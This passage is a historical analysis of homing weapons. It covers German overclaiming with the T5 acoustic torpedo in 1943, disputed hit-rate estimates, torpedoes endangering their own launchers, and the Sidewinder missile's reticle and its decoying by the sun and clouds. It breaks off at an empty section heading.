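In May 1943 the Allies destroyed 41 U-boats, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, head of the German Navy, withdrew the others from the North Atlantic. They returned in September with the T5. *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs* (Fisher, 1993) describes how Group Leuthen, a pack of about 20 boats, lay in wait for two convoys sailing west from Britain, ONS 18 and ON 202. Seventeen of the boats carried four T5s each.

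Early on 20 September U-270 fired a T5 that hit the stern of the frigate HMS *Lagan*. *Lagan* reached port under tow but was a total loss. Near dawn U-238 got past the escorts and sank two merchant ships with ordinary torpedoes. The Allies merged the convoys into one of 65 merchant ships and 12 escorts, and a support group brought at least five more warships. That night U-305 sank the Canadian destroyer *St. Croix* and U-952 sank the corvette HMS *Polyanthus*. The frigate HMS *Itchen* picked up 82 survivors from the two ships.

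Fog then covered the convoy for most of two days. It lifted for about five hours on the evening of 22 September, and U-666 torpedoed *Itchen*. Only three men survived, and *Itchen* had rescued two of them two days earlier. Before morning U-238 sank three more merchant ships and U-952 sank one. The Germans broke off the operation on 23 September, having lost three U-boats.

During the battle the U-boats reported their successes by radio, and the command entered them in *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*. The table sets those claims beside the ships that each boat hit, according to Fisher:

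| U-boat | Escorts claimed | Escorts hit |
|---|---|---|
| U-270 | 1 sunk, 1 probably sunk | *Lagan* (total loss) |
| U-305 | 2 sunk | *St. Croix* (sunk) |
| U-952 | 2 sunk | *Polyanthus* (sunk) |
| U-666 | 2 sunk | *Itchen* (sunk) |
| U-260 | 2 sunk | None |
| U-229, U-641, U-758 | 1 sunk each | None |
| U-377, U-584 | 1 probably sunk each | None |
| Total | 12 sunk, 3 probably sunk | 4 hit, 3 of them sunk |

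Each of the four boats that hit an escort claimed two. Some of these double claims may come from two explosions near the same ship. The other six boats hit no escorts but claimed seven between them. The command also recorded some doubtful claims as certain. Its account of the first night describes three of the ten escorts as only probably sunk, but the list of successes at the end of that day's entry omits the "probably".

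The German claims for merchant ships were more accurate than those for escorts. The command counted nine merchant ships sunk, totalling 46,500 tons, and two more torpedoed. The convoy lost six, all to U-238 and U-952. The Germans overstated their merchant sinkings by half, while they claimed four times as many escorts as they sank. Some crews probably had a better view when they attacked merchant ships, but U-377 claimed a 5,000-ton ship after aiming by hydrophone alone, and none of the six losses matches that claim.

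Later accounts differ on what the Germans claimed. Fisher gives 12 escorts and seven merchant ships. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* cites a German order that claimed 12 escorts sunk, three damaged and nine merchant ships sunk. Nine is better supported because it appears in both the command's log and a Berlin news agency report, which the Greymouth Evening Star printed in New Zealand on 27 September 1943 under the title *Convoy and U-Boats*. The log and the report both describe the other three escorts as probably sunk, so "damaged" seems to be a later change.

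The Allies had announced their true loss of three escort vessels by 11 October, when the Ashburton Guardian's *Sinkings by U-Boats* (1943) appeared. But the Germans had little reason to believe the announcement, since navies at war often hide their losses.

### New escorts in the fog

After the first night of the battle, the command believed that it had removed most of the convoy's protection and that the merchant ships would now be easy to attack. When the fog lifted, the U-boats met a strong escort again. The simplest explanation was that most of the escorts had never sunk, but the command concluded that the enemy had used the two days of fog to bring up new ones.

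That conclusion had some basis, because a support group had reinforced the convoy. But the convoy and its support group had at least 17 warships before the second night of attacks, and the U-boats had sunk two. An officer who believed the reports of ten or more sinkings needed new escorts to explain the warships the boats still saw. The command then counted five more destroyers as sunk that night and regretted that the fog had returned just as the way to the convoy was open.

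### The hit rate in German hands

The command counted 24 T5s fired in the battle, with 13 certain hits, three probable hits, seven failures and one torpedo stuck in its tube. The hit rate in the log, 54 percent, includes only the certain hits. Adding the probable ones would make it 67 percent. The command counted all 13 certain hits as sinkings, 12 of destroyers and one of a freighter. If only the four escorts in the table were hit, the rate was 4 out of 24, or 17 percent, and a little higher if one of them took two torpedoes.

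The figure mattered more than usual because the Germans had skipped much of the testing. On the normal schedule the T5 would not have been ready until early 1944. Dönitz ordered it for October 1943 and then, in July, moved the date forward to 1 August. The command acknowledged in its log that doing this without the usual trials was a great risk. It had also judged the T4, the T5's slower predecessor, on very little evidence. Crews fired three T4s in the Atlantic in early 1943. One sank a freighter, one was reported as a hit "without closer observation", and one failed because of a wrong setting. The command concluded that these shots had proved the weapon's possibilities in principle.

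After September the command planned to issue T5s to all its operational boats. In mid-October it sent 17 boats against another convoy, ONS 20. By its own count they sank one ship and torpedoed two others, and six U-boats did not return. The command judged this against its September figures and called it a failure "in contrast to the success" of that month. It blamed Allied aircraft and asked for stronger anti-aircraft guns.

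Reports of success kept arriving. OP-20-G's *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, the American codebreakers' history of what they learned from German radio, quotes a message of 12 October that claimed five destroyers and three freighters sunk in nine days. On 25 November Dönitz's command told its captains that the torpedo had "fundamentally altered the U-boat-destroyer relationship". In late December U-541 reported sinking three destroyers in one attack, using T5s and a balloon that gave false radar echoes. The command then urged all boats to use both. An order of 28 December also recommended the T5 for "blind" firing by hydrophone, which would produce more shots whose results nobody could see.

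By spring 1944 Dönitz seems to have begun to suspect that the T5 was less effective than he had hoped, but the Navy still valued it highly. When the Germans evacuated their U-boat bases in France that summer, they made it a priority to remove the T5s and their testing equipment. Even after months of worsening results, the Japanese naval attaché in Berlin reported to Tokyo on 29 January 1945 that 43 percent of the acoustic torpedoes fired since their introduction had hit.

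The attaché's figure is lower than the 54 percent of the first battle, so the German figures did show some decline. Nobody knows which shots it covered, and the Germans may have given their ally a flattering number. OP-20-G still uses it, along with the many sinkings that U-boats reported, to support the German command's high opinion of the T5. The codebreakers had read the messages correctly, but they could not correct for what crews had misheard underwater.

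### Counts made after the war

Later histories put the hit rate far lower but disagree on the figure. Gregory, in *Surface Ships defences*, gives 464 T5s fired and 77 hits, or 16.6 percent, and says that eight of the hits were on ships towing Foxer. He attributes the figures to unnamed German records. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives an estimate of 700 fired and 77 hits. Another common version is about 650 fired and 77 ships sunk.

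The 77 is more likely to be a count of hits than of sinkings, because many ships survived a T5 hit. By the end of the war American analysts had identified 51 probable T5 hits on Allied ships, and their percentages imply that about 29 of these led to a sinking. At that rate, 77 sinkings would mean about 135 hits, far more than either side's records of damaged ships suggest.

The number fired is harder to settle. NavWeaps gives 640 T5s used, excluding tests, torpedoes destroyed by bombing in depots, and those lost aboard sunken ships. Gregory's 464 might cover only shots with a surviving firing report, which would exclude those from many U-boats that never came home. If the 77 hits came from a fuller list that included Allied losses, his hit rate would be too high. This would explain the difference, but none of these accounts gives the method behind its totals.

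| Basis of the count | Fired | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German command, September 1943 | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| Same shots, with the four escorts hit | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| Japanese attaché, January 1945 | Not given | Not given | 43% |
| Gregory | 464 | 77 | 17% |
| NavWeaps total, with 77 hits | 640 | 77 | 12% |
| Weapons and Warfare | 700 | 77 | 11% |
| NavWeaps total, with the American count of hits | 640 | 51 | 8% |

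The best estimate is probably about 12 percent, since NavWeaps at least states what its total excludes, but a range of 8 to 17 percent is safer. Even 17 percent is well under half the figure reported to Tokyo.

The American count of 51 may be too low. Investigators often had trouble telling whether a torpedo was acoustic, so they may have attributed some T5 hits to ordinary torpedoes. They may also have attributed some ordinary torpedo hits to the T5.

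### Seven ships with noisemakers

*Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* divides the 51 probable hits by the type of ship and what it was doing at the time:

| | Escorts and other anti-submarine ships | Merchant ships |
|---|---|---|
| Towing a noisemaker | 7 | 0 |
| Moving at under 9 knots | 3 | 1 |
| Probably no countermeasure | 22 | 18 |
| Total | 32 | 19 |
| T5 hits that sank the ship | 44% | 79% |
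| Other torpedo hits that sank the ship | 84% | 82% |

The T5 was much less deadly to escorts than ordinary torpedoes were. According to the analysts, this was because 63 percent of its hits on escorts were near the stern, where the crew could often contain the damage. So even when a U-boat's crew correctly heard a hit, the escort was slightly more likely to stay afloat than to sink.

Of the seven ships hit while towing a noisemaker, three had the Canadian CAT, two had a single British Foxer in poor condition, and two had versions of the American FXR. In at least two cases, the torpedo had probably run into the ship on its way to the noisemaker. More ships may have been towing CAT than the other devices, so the three hits on ships with CAT do not show that it was the worst.

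The same problem affects the comparison between the seven ships with a noisemaker and the 25 without one. It is tempting to conclude that noisemakers worked, since most of the victims had none. But the result depends on how many T5s the U-boats fired at each group. Let *s* be the share of T5s fired at escorts that were towing a noisemaker. The chance of a hit on a ship with a noisemaker, divided by the chance for a ship without one, is then:

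relative risk = 7(1 − *s*) / 25*s*

The 32 hits alone can't show whether noisemakers protected ships, because the relative risk depends on *s*, the share of shots fired at ships with noisemakers. If *s* was 50 percent, the relative risk is 0.28, so a noisemaker cut the danger by almost three quarters. If *s* was 22 percent, the relative risk is 1 and the noisemaker made no difference. If *s* was 10 percent, ships with noisemakers were two and a half times as likely to be hit as ships without them.

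The Allies could not find *s* from their own records because those records left out most of the T5s that missed. A torpedo could circle a noisemaker until its battery ran down, then sink without anyone on the ship knowing it had been there. Escort crews often did not know about the U-boat either. In seven of the first 14 attacks in which a T5 probably hit an escort, nobody suspected a U-boat until it was within 2,500 yards.

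### The records that would settle it

To check the results of T5 attacks, analysts would need a list of every T5 fired, with its time, place and target, and would have to match each shot with the logs of nearby Allied ships. The logs could show whether the target was towing a noisemaker and whether it was damaged. The analysts hoped to get the list of shots from punched cards that the German Admiralty kept on each torpedo used.

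The cards covered only U-boats that got home, which may have had different results from the ones that escorts sank. U-229 radioed that it had sunk a destroyer in the September battle, and the command counted the claim, but HMS *Keppel* rammed and sank the U-boat before it could bring back a full report.

The cards also depended on what the crews had observed. The *Torpedo Firing Report form typical of those used in 1939-1942* left space after the commander's signature for "commentary, analysis and decision", so a reviewer could question a claim. This review worked best when there was other evidence. In one report from a convoy attack, the U-boat dived at once and its crew heard sinking noises among the depth charges. They later surfaced and saw one ship burning and sinking, and a German aircraft saw the other go down. A crew that fired a T5 in mid-Atlantic fog and stayed under had no such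 sightings to confirm what it heard.

Even a complete list of shots would leave out any attacks that German captains gave up because a ship was towing a noisemaker.

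## Keeping torpedoes away from their launchers and friendly ships

U-boat crews dived after firing a T5 because the torpedo could home on their own boat, which was the closest vessel to it. Its steering circuit responded to German and British propellers alike. The T5 worked against ships making 10 to 18 knots, speeds a surfaced U-boat could also reach.

Soon after launch, a torpedo received more noise from its own U-boat than from the target because the U-boat was closer. According to *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, crews in the September 1943 battle fired most of their T5s from ahead of an escort, at about 3,000 metres. If the escort and the U-boat are equally loud and the escort's movement is ignored, a torpedo that has run 400 metres has the escort 2,600 metres ahead and the U-boat 400 metres behind. The U-boat's noise then reaches the torpedo with six and a half times the pressure of the escort's,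 a difference of about 16 decibels.

While the torpedo ran straight, its weak response to sound from behind protected the U-boat. The U-boat was in danger when the torpedo turned. On the setting for shots from ahead, a T5 that lost its target kept its rudder over and ran in circles of about 40 seconds each, pointing its hydrophones back toward the U-boat once per circle.

### Torpedoes that came back

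The best-documented incident was in the Indian Ocean on 5 August 1944, when U-198 fired an acoustic torpedo at a Liberty ship, a type of American cargo vessel. According to the German command's log, cited by Llewellyn-Jones (2007) in *Just like a Training Exercise*, the torpedo malfunctioned, circled back and exploded close to the U-boat, slightly damaging it. British and Indian forces sank U-198 a week later.

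Even this case doesn't show that the torpedo homed on U-198, because torpedoes with no homing system also came back. *The Fate of the U-869 Reexamined, Part III* (Chatterton, Kohler and Yurga, 2009) lists a dozen American submarines whose torpedoes ran in circles. Two of them, *Tang* and *Tullibee*, sank as a result. After *Sargo*'s torpedo circled, a torpedoman found its gyroscope still in the storage can. The same fault is more dangerous in a homing torpedo, because it only has to come close enough to detect its launcher's propellers, whereas an ordinary torpedo would hit the launcher only by chance.

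Accounts of the T5 also describe U-862 crash-diving to avoid its own torpedo. The usual short version gives no date and does not cite the boat's log, so it is weaker evidence than the report from U-198.

The evidence for actual sinkings is weaker still. U-972 and U-377 both disappeared, and Chatterton and his co-authors cite the U-boat historian Jak Mallmann Showell for the suspicion that the boats' own torpedoes sank them. This has not been confirmed, as there were no survivors and there is no wreckage to examine. The same article also includes U-305 and U-47, but U-47 disappeared in 1941, two years before the T5 entered service. Robert Coppock, a U-boat expert at the British Ministry of Defence, hinted to Chatterton and his co-authors that his office knew of five boats hit by their own T5s, but he did not name the boats.

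U-869 is the only case with a wreck. The official American history credits two destroyer escorts, USS *Howard D. Crow* and USS *Koiner*, with sinking it by depth charge on 11 February 1945. Chatterton and colleagues, who found the wreck off New Jersey in 1991, think that a T5 had already sunk it. They saw damage typical of depth charges near the stern, but far worse damage at the control room, where an explosion had torn away the port side. Hatches had blown open along the whole boat, which they take to mean that it was still full of air. The ships' captains had found very little oil and concluded at the time that they were attacking an old wreck.

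This is a stronger argument against the depth charges than for a T5. The steel around the control room bends outward, and every explosives expert the divers consulted said this meant an explosion inside the hull. The divers suggest that the torpedo's charge cut through the hull and went on exploding inside. A torpedo homing on propellers would also be more likely to hit near the stern, as most T5s that hit escorts did. The divers do not think they have enough evidence to rewrite the history.

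T5 torpedoes sometimes circled back, and one or more may well have sunk the U-boat that fired it, but nobody has proved this for any particular boat. The firmest cases are near misses, because only surviving crews could report what happened. These cases therefore give little idea of how many boats were lost this way.

### The enabling run

The T5's built-in protection was an enabling run, the first stretch of its course, when a gyroscope steered it instead of its hydrophones. The German command's log gives the distance as 400 metres. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* gives 500, which American analysts worked out from a firing table the Allies recovered from a U-boat scuttled off India.

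The American report adds that the hydrophones took control 30 seconds after firing. At 24.5 knots a torpedo covers about 380 metres in that time, which fits the German distance better. The German figure is also first-hand, so the run was probably 400 metres in 1943. The firing table turned up in spring 1944 and might describe a later version, since the command had asked for a longer run by then.

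An enabling run makes close shots impossible, because the torpedo may pass the target before it starts to home. The analysts found that the firing table left a margin, so that the target's propellers would still be at least 200 metres ahead when homing began. For an escort coming straight at the U-boat, the shortest possible shot is the enabling run, plus 200 metres, plus the distance that the escort covers in the meantime. For a 15-knot escort this gives:

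| Enabling run | Time before homing begins | Shortest shot from ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 400 metres | 32 seconds | 850 metres |
| 500 metres | 40 seconds | 1,010 metres |
| 800 metres | 64 seconds | 1,490 metres |

German designers kept the run before homing short to allow close shots. The T4 ran 720 metres before homing, and after its first trials the Navy wanted to extend that to 1,000. The T5 ran only 400 metres, so it began to home while it was still dangerously close to the U-boat. In the later American trials, it detected a 16-knot escort from more than 600 yards (about 550 metres). If a surfaced U-boat was nearly as loud, it was well within range when homing began.

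After the September battle, the command decided it had chosen wrongly. Crews had fired from so far away that a longer run would hardly ever have mattered, but the short run forced them to dive after almost every shot. Only a boat that fired just from its stern tubes could move away on the surface instead. In the log, the command asked for an adjustable run as soon as possible, with a setting of about 800 metres so that boats could stay on the surface.

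### The order to dive

Diving protected the U-boat because the T5 ran at a set depth and steered only left and right. The torpedo could turn toward a submerged boat and still pass over it. But after diving, the crew could no longer see the attack.

A U-boat's safety also depended on how quickly it dived. According to *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, on 26 January 1944 the command told all boats that after firing an acoustic torpedo from a bow tube they had to reach 30 metres "not in 60 seconds, but as quickly as possible". A T5 completed its enabling run in about 30 seconds, so a boat that took the full 60 seconds to dive could still be near the surface when the torpedo began to home.

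Later accounts often describe an order, issued after the incidents with U-972 and U-862, to dive to 60 metres and keep completely silent. Silence would have helped, since the torpedo followed noise. But the January order gives a depth of 30 metres and does not mention silence, and the only 60 in it is a number of seconds. There may have been a separate order, since Coppock said that the command warned its captains twice. If not, somebody probably confused the seconds with metres.

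The January order cannot have been a response to either incident. Five days later the log still listed U-972 as returning home, along with U-377 and U-305, and U-862 was not among the boats at sea. The command had been telling crews to crash-dive since the previous September, so it seems to have inferred the danger from the torpedo's design before it had any losses to explain.

### FIDO's ceiling

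FIDO posed less of a threat to its launcher, since an aircraft dropped it, but it could endanger friendly ships nearby. A depth ceiling therefore stopped it from following a sound above a set depth. Milford's history for the Naval Submarine League puts the ceiling at about 40 feet, while WW2DB's *Mark XXIV Torpedo* gives 30. Milford also describes 40 as an example of a preset value, so both figures may be correct for different settings.

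The ceiling also protected surfaced U-boats, so a commander who saw an aircraft coming could stay safe from FIDO by staying on the surface. Any ceiling deep enough to protect escorts would have had this effect, because a surfaced submarine and an escort float in the same layer of water.

For part of 1943, many U-boat commanders had orders to stay on the surface and fight aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the German Navy gave these orders, and fitted its boats with more anti-aircraft guns, on the theory that a submarine was most vulnerable as it dived. U-66 tried this against an American Avenger, a carrier-based bomber, which dropped two depth bombs and a FIDO. The FIDO missed, possibly because of its depth ceiling, although nobody on either side could have seen what it did underwater.

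The Germans knew nothing about FIDO, so they had not chosen the tactic to defeat it. The tactic did not work well, and Dönitz had withdrawn it by late 1943. Aircraft often carried depth charges alongside FIDO, as WW2DB's list of attacks shows, and could use them on a boat that stayed on the surface. If the boat dived, it went below FIDO's ceiling, and the aircrew could drop the torpedo.

Removing the ceiling would have helped the Allies very little, because almost any surfaced submarine could outrun FIDO, which made 12 knots. Only a stopped or slow U-boat, such as one taking on fuel, would have been in much more danger.

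Merchant ships would have been in far more danger. ON 202, the faster of the two convoys in the September battle, made 9 to 9.5 knots. A FIDO chasing a 9.5-knot ship from directly astern would close at 2.5 knots, gaining about 1,270 yards over its 15-minute battery life. Without a ceiling, FIDO would have caught merchant ships more easily than it could catch the surfaced U-boats attacking them.

### HMS *Biter* and the rule about escorts

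Besides the ceiling, the Allies relied on a rule about when the torpedoes could be used. According to Milford, aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes when they were working with surface ships against a submarine. This meant that aircraft could not use their most effective weapon in joint hunts. The rule also depended on aircrews knowing where the friendly ships were.

Milford reports that a homing torpedo nevertheless chased HMS *Biter*, a British escort carrier, and that the incident inspired a line of verse, "BITER bitten by FIDO". He does not give a date, explain how it happened, or say that the torpedo hit the ship, though the verse suggests it did.

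A FIDO could have chased *Biter* even if its ceiling had worked. In Milford's description of the circuit, a FIDO that rose too far went back to depth control, which governed the diving rudder. He describes nothing that would have kept the other rudder from turning toward a ship overhead, so the torpedo could have followed *Biter* from below without being able to reach it. Without a fuller report, this is only one possible explanation.

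### The Mark 27's floor

American submarines received their own homing torpedo in 1944. The Mark 27, known as Cutie, was a FIDO with wooden rails to fit a submarine's larger torpedo tube, new starting controls, and a depth floor instead of the ceiling. The floor switched off the homing below a set depth, so a submarine that fired from below that depth and stayed there was safe from its own torpedo.

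FIDO and the first Mark 27 used essentially the same method to find a noise and steer toward it. A depth switch largely determined whether they attacked submarines or ships. FIDO's switch kept it too deep to hit ships, while the Mark 27's kept it too shallow to hit submerged submarines.

Crews fired 106 Mark 27s at enemy escorts and scored 33 hits, sinking 24 ships and damaging nine. The hit rate of 31 percent was at least about twice the best estimate for the T5. The later Mark 28, a full-sized homing torpedo that ran at 20 knots, scored four hits from 14 shots.

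Comparing the Mark 27 with the T5 is not a fair test of the two designs. The Mark 27 was as slow as FIDO, so it was useful mainly against escorts moving slowly as they searched for a submarine, and American captains had good reason to save it for those targets. The American figures may also be too high, as the German ones were, if they rest on what crews heard underwater.

The floor protected the launching submarine only if the captain did not come up too soon, and it prevented the torpedo from attacking another submarine below it. After the war, the Navy wanted submarines to hunt submarines, and the Mark 27 Mod 4 could attack submerged targets. Because the launcher and the target might now be at the same depth, a simple floor could no longer protect one while letting the torpedo reach the other.

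### Devices against circling back

General Electric developed the Mark 35 after the war for both destroyers and submarines. According to NavWeaps, its protections included a run-out before the search began, a ceiling and a floor that the crew could set, and an "anti-circular feature" to stop the torpedo from turning back on its launcher.

Preventing a circular run is harder in a homing torpedo than in an ordinary one. An ordinary torpedo should settle on a straight course, so a long turn after that is a sign of a fault. The Mark 35 searched by circling, so a device that stopped every long turn would also have stopped the search.

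The run-out gave the target time to get away, which became clear only when the Navy tested the Mark 35 against a submarine that was free to evade. The torpedo was noisy, and the submarine could follow its direction almost from the moment of launch, while it was still running out to the search area.

Extra safety devices also gave the crew more to remember. The Mark 35 had one switch to ready the torpedo and another to keep its battery from starting by accident. Destroyer crews kept overlooking the battery switch, so the torpedoes did not run. After the designers removed that switch, apparent failures fell sharply.

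### When depth and distance mislead

Each of these protections left the proxy signal unchanged and limited where or when the torpedo could follow it. None enabled the torpedo to distinguish friendly ships from enemy ones. This was sensible because engineers could measure depth and distance run much more easily than they could identify a ship by its sound.

But depth and distance run are also only substitutes for what the designers cared about. They wanted the T5 to be far from its U-boat before it began to home, but the torpedo measured only how far it had travelled. The two distances are the same only if it travels in a straight line. The captured torpedoes had a turning radius of 80 yards, so their tightest full circle was about 460 metres around. If a gyroscope fault sent a T5 into that turn as it left the tube, the enabling run would end after 400 metres and the hydrophones would take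 control when the torpedo was only about 60 metres from where it started.

The enabling run depended on the gyroscope, so it protected the U-boat least when the gyroscope failed, which was when the U-boat most needed protection. Diving still helped in that case. The U-boat needed both protections because its crew could not dive instantly and a torpedo did not always run straight.

FIDO's ceiling rested on the assumption that vessels near the surface were friendly and anything deeper was an enemy. If a U-boat surfaced, the torpedo was wasted, which the designers could accept for the sake of safety. It was much more dangerous when a friendly submarine dived, because the ceiling did not protect it. Only the aircrew could prevent an attack on it, by knowing which submarines were in the area.

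An exercise with the Mark 35 shows how difficult that could be. The destroyer USS *Sarsfield* was hunting the submarine USS *Manta*, the exercise target. *Sarsfield*'s crew made contact almost at once, classified it as a submarine and fired within 15 minutes. The torpedo ran out to the area, began its search and hit something other than *Manta*, hard enough for the sonar crews of both vessels to hear the impact.

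The review board declared the run invalid. Reports of "snooper submarines" spying on the exercises were widespread, and participants wondered whether one had got in the way. If so, neither the run-out nor the depth limits could have prevented the hit, because the intruder was where the target was supposed to be.

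## Heat-seeking missiles, the sun and flares

In 1947 William McLean, a physicist at the US Navy's weapons laboratory in the Mojave Desert, began designing a rocket that would steer toward the heat of a jet engine. Nobody had asked for it. The Navy and the Air Force wanted missiles that worked in all weather, which meant using radar, because clouds block the infrared radiation that hot objects give off. According to Invention & Technology's *Sidewinder* (1989), whose co-author Howard Wilcox later headed the project, McLean reasoned that most bombers would attack from above 20,000 feet, where there are few clouds, and that a simple missile that worked 90 percent of the time would be better than one too complicated to work reliably.

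The missile entered service in 1956 as the Sidewinder, named after a desert rattlesnake that senses the heat of its prey. Smithsonian magazine's *Sidewinder* mentions another name, the Low I.Q. Homing Head, which the Navy turned down. To win over visiting officials, McLean's team mounted a seeker on an old radar antenna so that it steered the antenna. It followed aircraft overhead and also a distant person holding a lighted cigarette, much as the electric dog had followed a lamp.

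Target drones were expensive, so in tests the Sidewinder team fixed small burning heat sources to the drones' wing tips. The missiles usually knocked these off and did no other damage. The Sidewinder's designers were therefore among the first people to divert the missile with a decoy.

### A disc that makes heat flicker

The AIM-9B was the first version of the Sidewinder to enter full production. *Raytheon (Philco/General Electric) AAM-N-7/GAR-8/AIM-9 Sidewinder*, an entry in an online directory of American missiles, puts production at more than 80,000 by 1962. The missile's detector was a single cell of lead sulphide, whose electrical resistance changes when infrared radiation falls on it. The cell received heat from a cone 4 degrees wide, which is about 140 metres across at a distance of 2 kilometres.

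A single cell measures only the total heat from everything in that circle. FIDO could compare the sound at opposite hydrophones, but the Sidewinder had only one cell, so its designers put a spinning patterned disc, called a reticle, in front of it.

*History of the Electro-Optical Guided Missiles* (Hpasp, 2016), which an anonymous editor compiled from published handbooks, explains the principle with a simple example. A mirror focuses the scene onto the disc, which sits in front of the cell. On one half of the disc, five clear spokes alternate with five opaque ones. The other half is an even grey that lets through half the radiation. The disc turns 100 times a second.

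A distant tailpipe makes an image narrower than a spoke. As the spoked half of the disc sweeps across the image, the spokes cover and uncover it, and the signal from the cell flickers 1,000 times a second. The flicker stops while the grey half passes, so the signal contains one burst of flicker for each turn of the disc.

The timing of the burst gives the direction of the source. Bursts from a source on the right and a source at the top would be a quarter of a turn, or 2.5 milliseconds, apart. The circuit compares the timing with the position of the disc and tilts the mirror until the source is in the centre, where the signal falls to zero. The mirror and disc spin together as a gyroscope, so they keep pointing the same way even when the missile turns.

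The signal that tilts the mirror also moves the missile's fins. Instead of pointing at its target as the T5 did, the Sidewinder turned in proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target was turning, a method called proportional navigation:

missile's rate of turn = *N* × line of sight's rate of turn

*N* is a number the designers choose. The idea comes from an old observation at sea, that another ship is on a collision course if it stays on the same bearing and keeps looking bigger. If the line of sight does not turn, the missile is heading for where the target will be and can fly straight on. This method made the Sidewinder much better than the T5 at catching a moving source, but it had no effect on which source the missile followed.

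### Clouds and the sun

The reticle also helped remove the background. An electronic filter let through only signals that flickered about 1,000 times a second. A cloud's image is usually wide enough to span several spokes. As one spoke uncovers part of the cloud, another covers a similar part, so the total signal hardly changes and the filter removes most of it.

For an evenly bright image that is *n* spokes wide, the strength of the flicker, compared with that of a tiny source giving the same total heat, is:

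flicker = | sin(*πn*/2) / (*πn*/2) |

| Width of the image | Flicker that remains |
|---|---|
| Much less than one spoke | 100% |
| Half a spoke | 90% |
| One spoke | 64% |
| Two spokes | 0% |
| Three spokes | 21% |
| Five spokes | 13% |

An image exactly two spokes wide always covers the equivalent of one clear spoke and one opaque spoke, so it does not flicker. The spoked half of the disc lets through half the radiation on average, and the grey half lets through the same amount, so a cloud that fills one side of the view does not make the signal rise and fall with each turn.

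Some cloud glare still got through. A very bright cloud five spokes wide keeps 13 percent of its flicker, which could be more than the whole signal from a faint tailpipe. Clouds also have bright edges and gaps, which make smaller images than the whole cloud.

The sun was a worse problem because it is small as well as bright. It is about half a degree across, an eighth of the width of the AIM-9B's field of view. If its image fell three-quarters of the way out from the centre of the example disc, it would span about 20 degrees of the disc, a little more than one spoke, so by the formula it would keep more than half its flicker. The reticle selected small, bright sources, which include the sun and glints of sunlight on water. The directory lists both the sun and reflections from the ground among the AIM-9B's weaknesses.

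Hpasp notes that real seekers used a chequered disc instead of plain spokes because it better filtered out large horizontal sources such as clouds and lakes. A long bright strip pointing toward the disc's centre can fit inside one spoke and flicker like a tailpipe. A chequered pattern also breaks up the strip along its length.

In June 1955 the Air Force tested the Sidewinder against another natural source of heat. A pilot fired the missile down at a drone over hot desert sand and destroyed it. But sand is a broad, fairly even background, which a reticle filters out well, so the test was weak evidence of how the missile would behave near a glint.

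### Why pilots had to fire from behind

The lead sulphide cell was uncooled, which limited its sensitivity, and it could detect little cooler than a tailpipe. A pilot therefore had to attack from behind, where the hot metal was in view. The directory gives the usable range as 900 metres to 4.8 kilometres against a non-manoeuvring target.

The mirror's limited tracking speed was another reason to attack from behind. It could follow a target at up to 8 degrees a second according to Hpasp, or 11 according to the directory. An aircraft flying straight across the view at 250 metres a second, 900 metres away, moves through about 16 degrees a second, which is too fast by either figure. Seen from directly behind, the same aircraft hardly moves across the view.

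These limits mattered less against the target McLean had in mind, a bomber flying steadily at high altitude. But over Vietnam, American pilots often fought small, agile MiG fighters near the ground, where thicker air slows a missile sooner and shortens its range. Hpasp puts the maximum launch range at 1.8 kilometres at sea level, compared with 10.6 kilometres at an altitude of 15 kilometres. If the minimum was still about 900 metres, a fighter closing on its target at 100 metres a second had nine seconds to fire. Fighting at low altitude also put more ground in the background and made cloud more likely.

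When the seeker detected a heat source, pilots heard a growl in their headsets. The growl did not identify the source, so they had to judge whether the missile was pointing at the MiG or at something near it.

### What went wrong in Vietnam

In 1968 the US Navy assigned Captain Frank Ault to find out why its missiles were performing so badly. Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), usually called the Ault Report, counts almost 600 air-to-air missiles fired by Navy and Air Force pilots between June 1965 and September 1968, and estimates about one kill for every ten attempts to fire.

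That figure includes the Sparrow, a larger, radar-guided missile that did worse than the Sidewinder. According to Hpasp, Air Force Phantoms launched 175 Sidewinders from 1965 to 1968 and destroyed 28 MiGs with them, or 16 percent. Wikipedia's *Ault Report* article gives 18 percent for the Sidewinder and 9.2 percent for the Sparrow during the main American bombing campaign of those years.

The total of 147 other Air Force launches does not separate missiles that followed the sun or another wrong heat source from those that failed in other ways. A missile's motor could fail to light, or its electronics could be faulty. A pilot could fire from too close, too far away or too far to one side. The MiG could also turn more sharply than the missile could follow.

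Some missiles failed before their guidance could matter. *All the Missiles Work* (Fino, 2010), a thesis for the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, describes a fight near Hanoi on 14 May 1967 in which Captain James Craig fired two Sparrows. He fired the first without the radar lock it needed, because the MiG was about to come too close. Its motor never lit, and it fell to the ground. He fired the second from a mile away with the radar apparently locked on, but it also fell to the ground. The Sparrow had a different seeker from the Sidewinder, but both missiles went through much the same chain of factories, depots and ships before use.

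Ault's team examined whether industry was building good missiles, whether depots and ships were looking after them, whether crews understood them and whether the repair system worked. More than 200 people met in August 1968 and identified slightly more than 200 problems. One of the main findings was that many missiles failed because crews had fired them outside their limits. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that Phantom pilots had not fired enough missiles in training. The Navy responded by setting up the school now known as Topgun.

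Air Force analysts, by contrast, thought the main problem with their own Sidewinders was reliability, according to a history posted in the forum thread *AIM-9L*. Both services may have been right, since they used different versions of the missile and trained their pilots differently. Neither service considered the sun or clouds the main problem.

The Navy's later AIM-9D had a nitrogen-cooled cell and a view 2.5 degrees wide instead of 4, which cut the area of background in view by about 60 percent. It did better than the Air Force's missiles, but it also had a more powerful motor and a larger warhead, so its results can't be credited to the seeker alone. The AIM-9H kept the narrower view and mainly replaced vacuum tubes with solid-state electronics. It had the highest kill rate of any Sidewinder in the war. That fits the Air Force's view that reliability was a large part of the problem, although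 pilots fired only a few AIM-9Hs and the designers had also made the mirror and the fins faster.

The sun and clouds probably drew away some of the missiles that missed in Vietnam. The published totals don't show how many, and there were enough other causes of misses that the number could be small.

### The loss of a B-52

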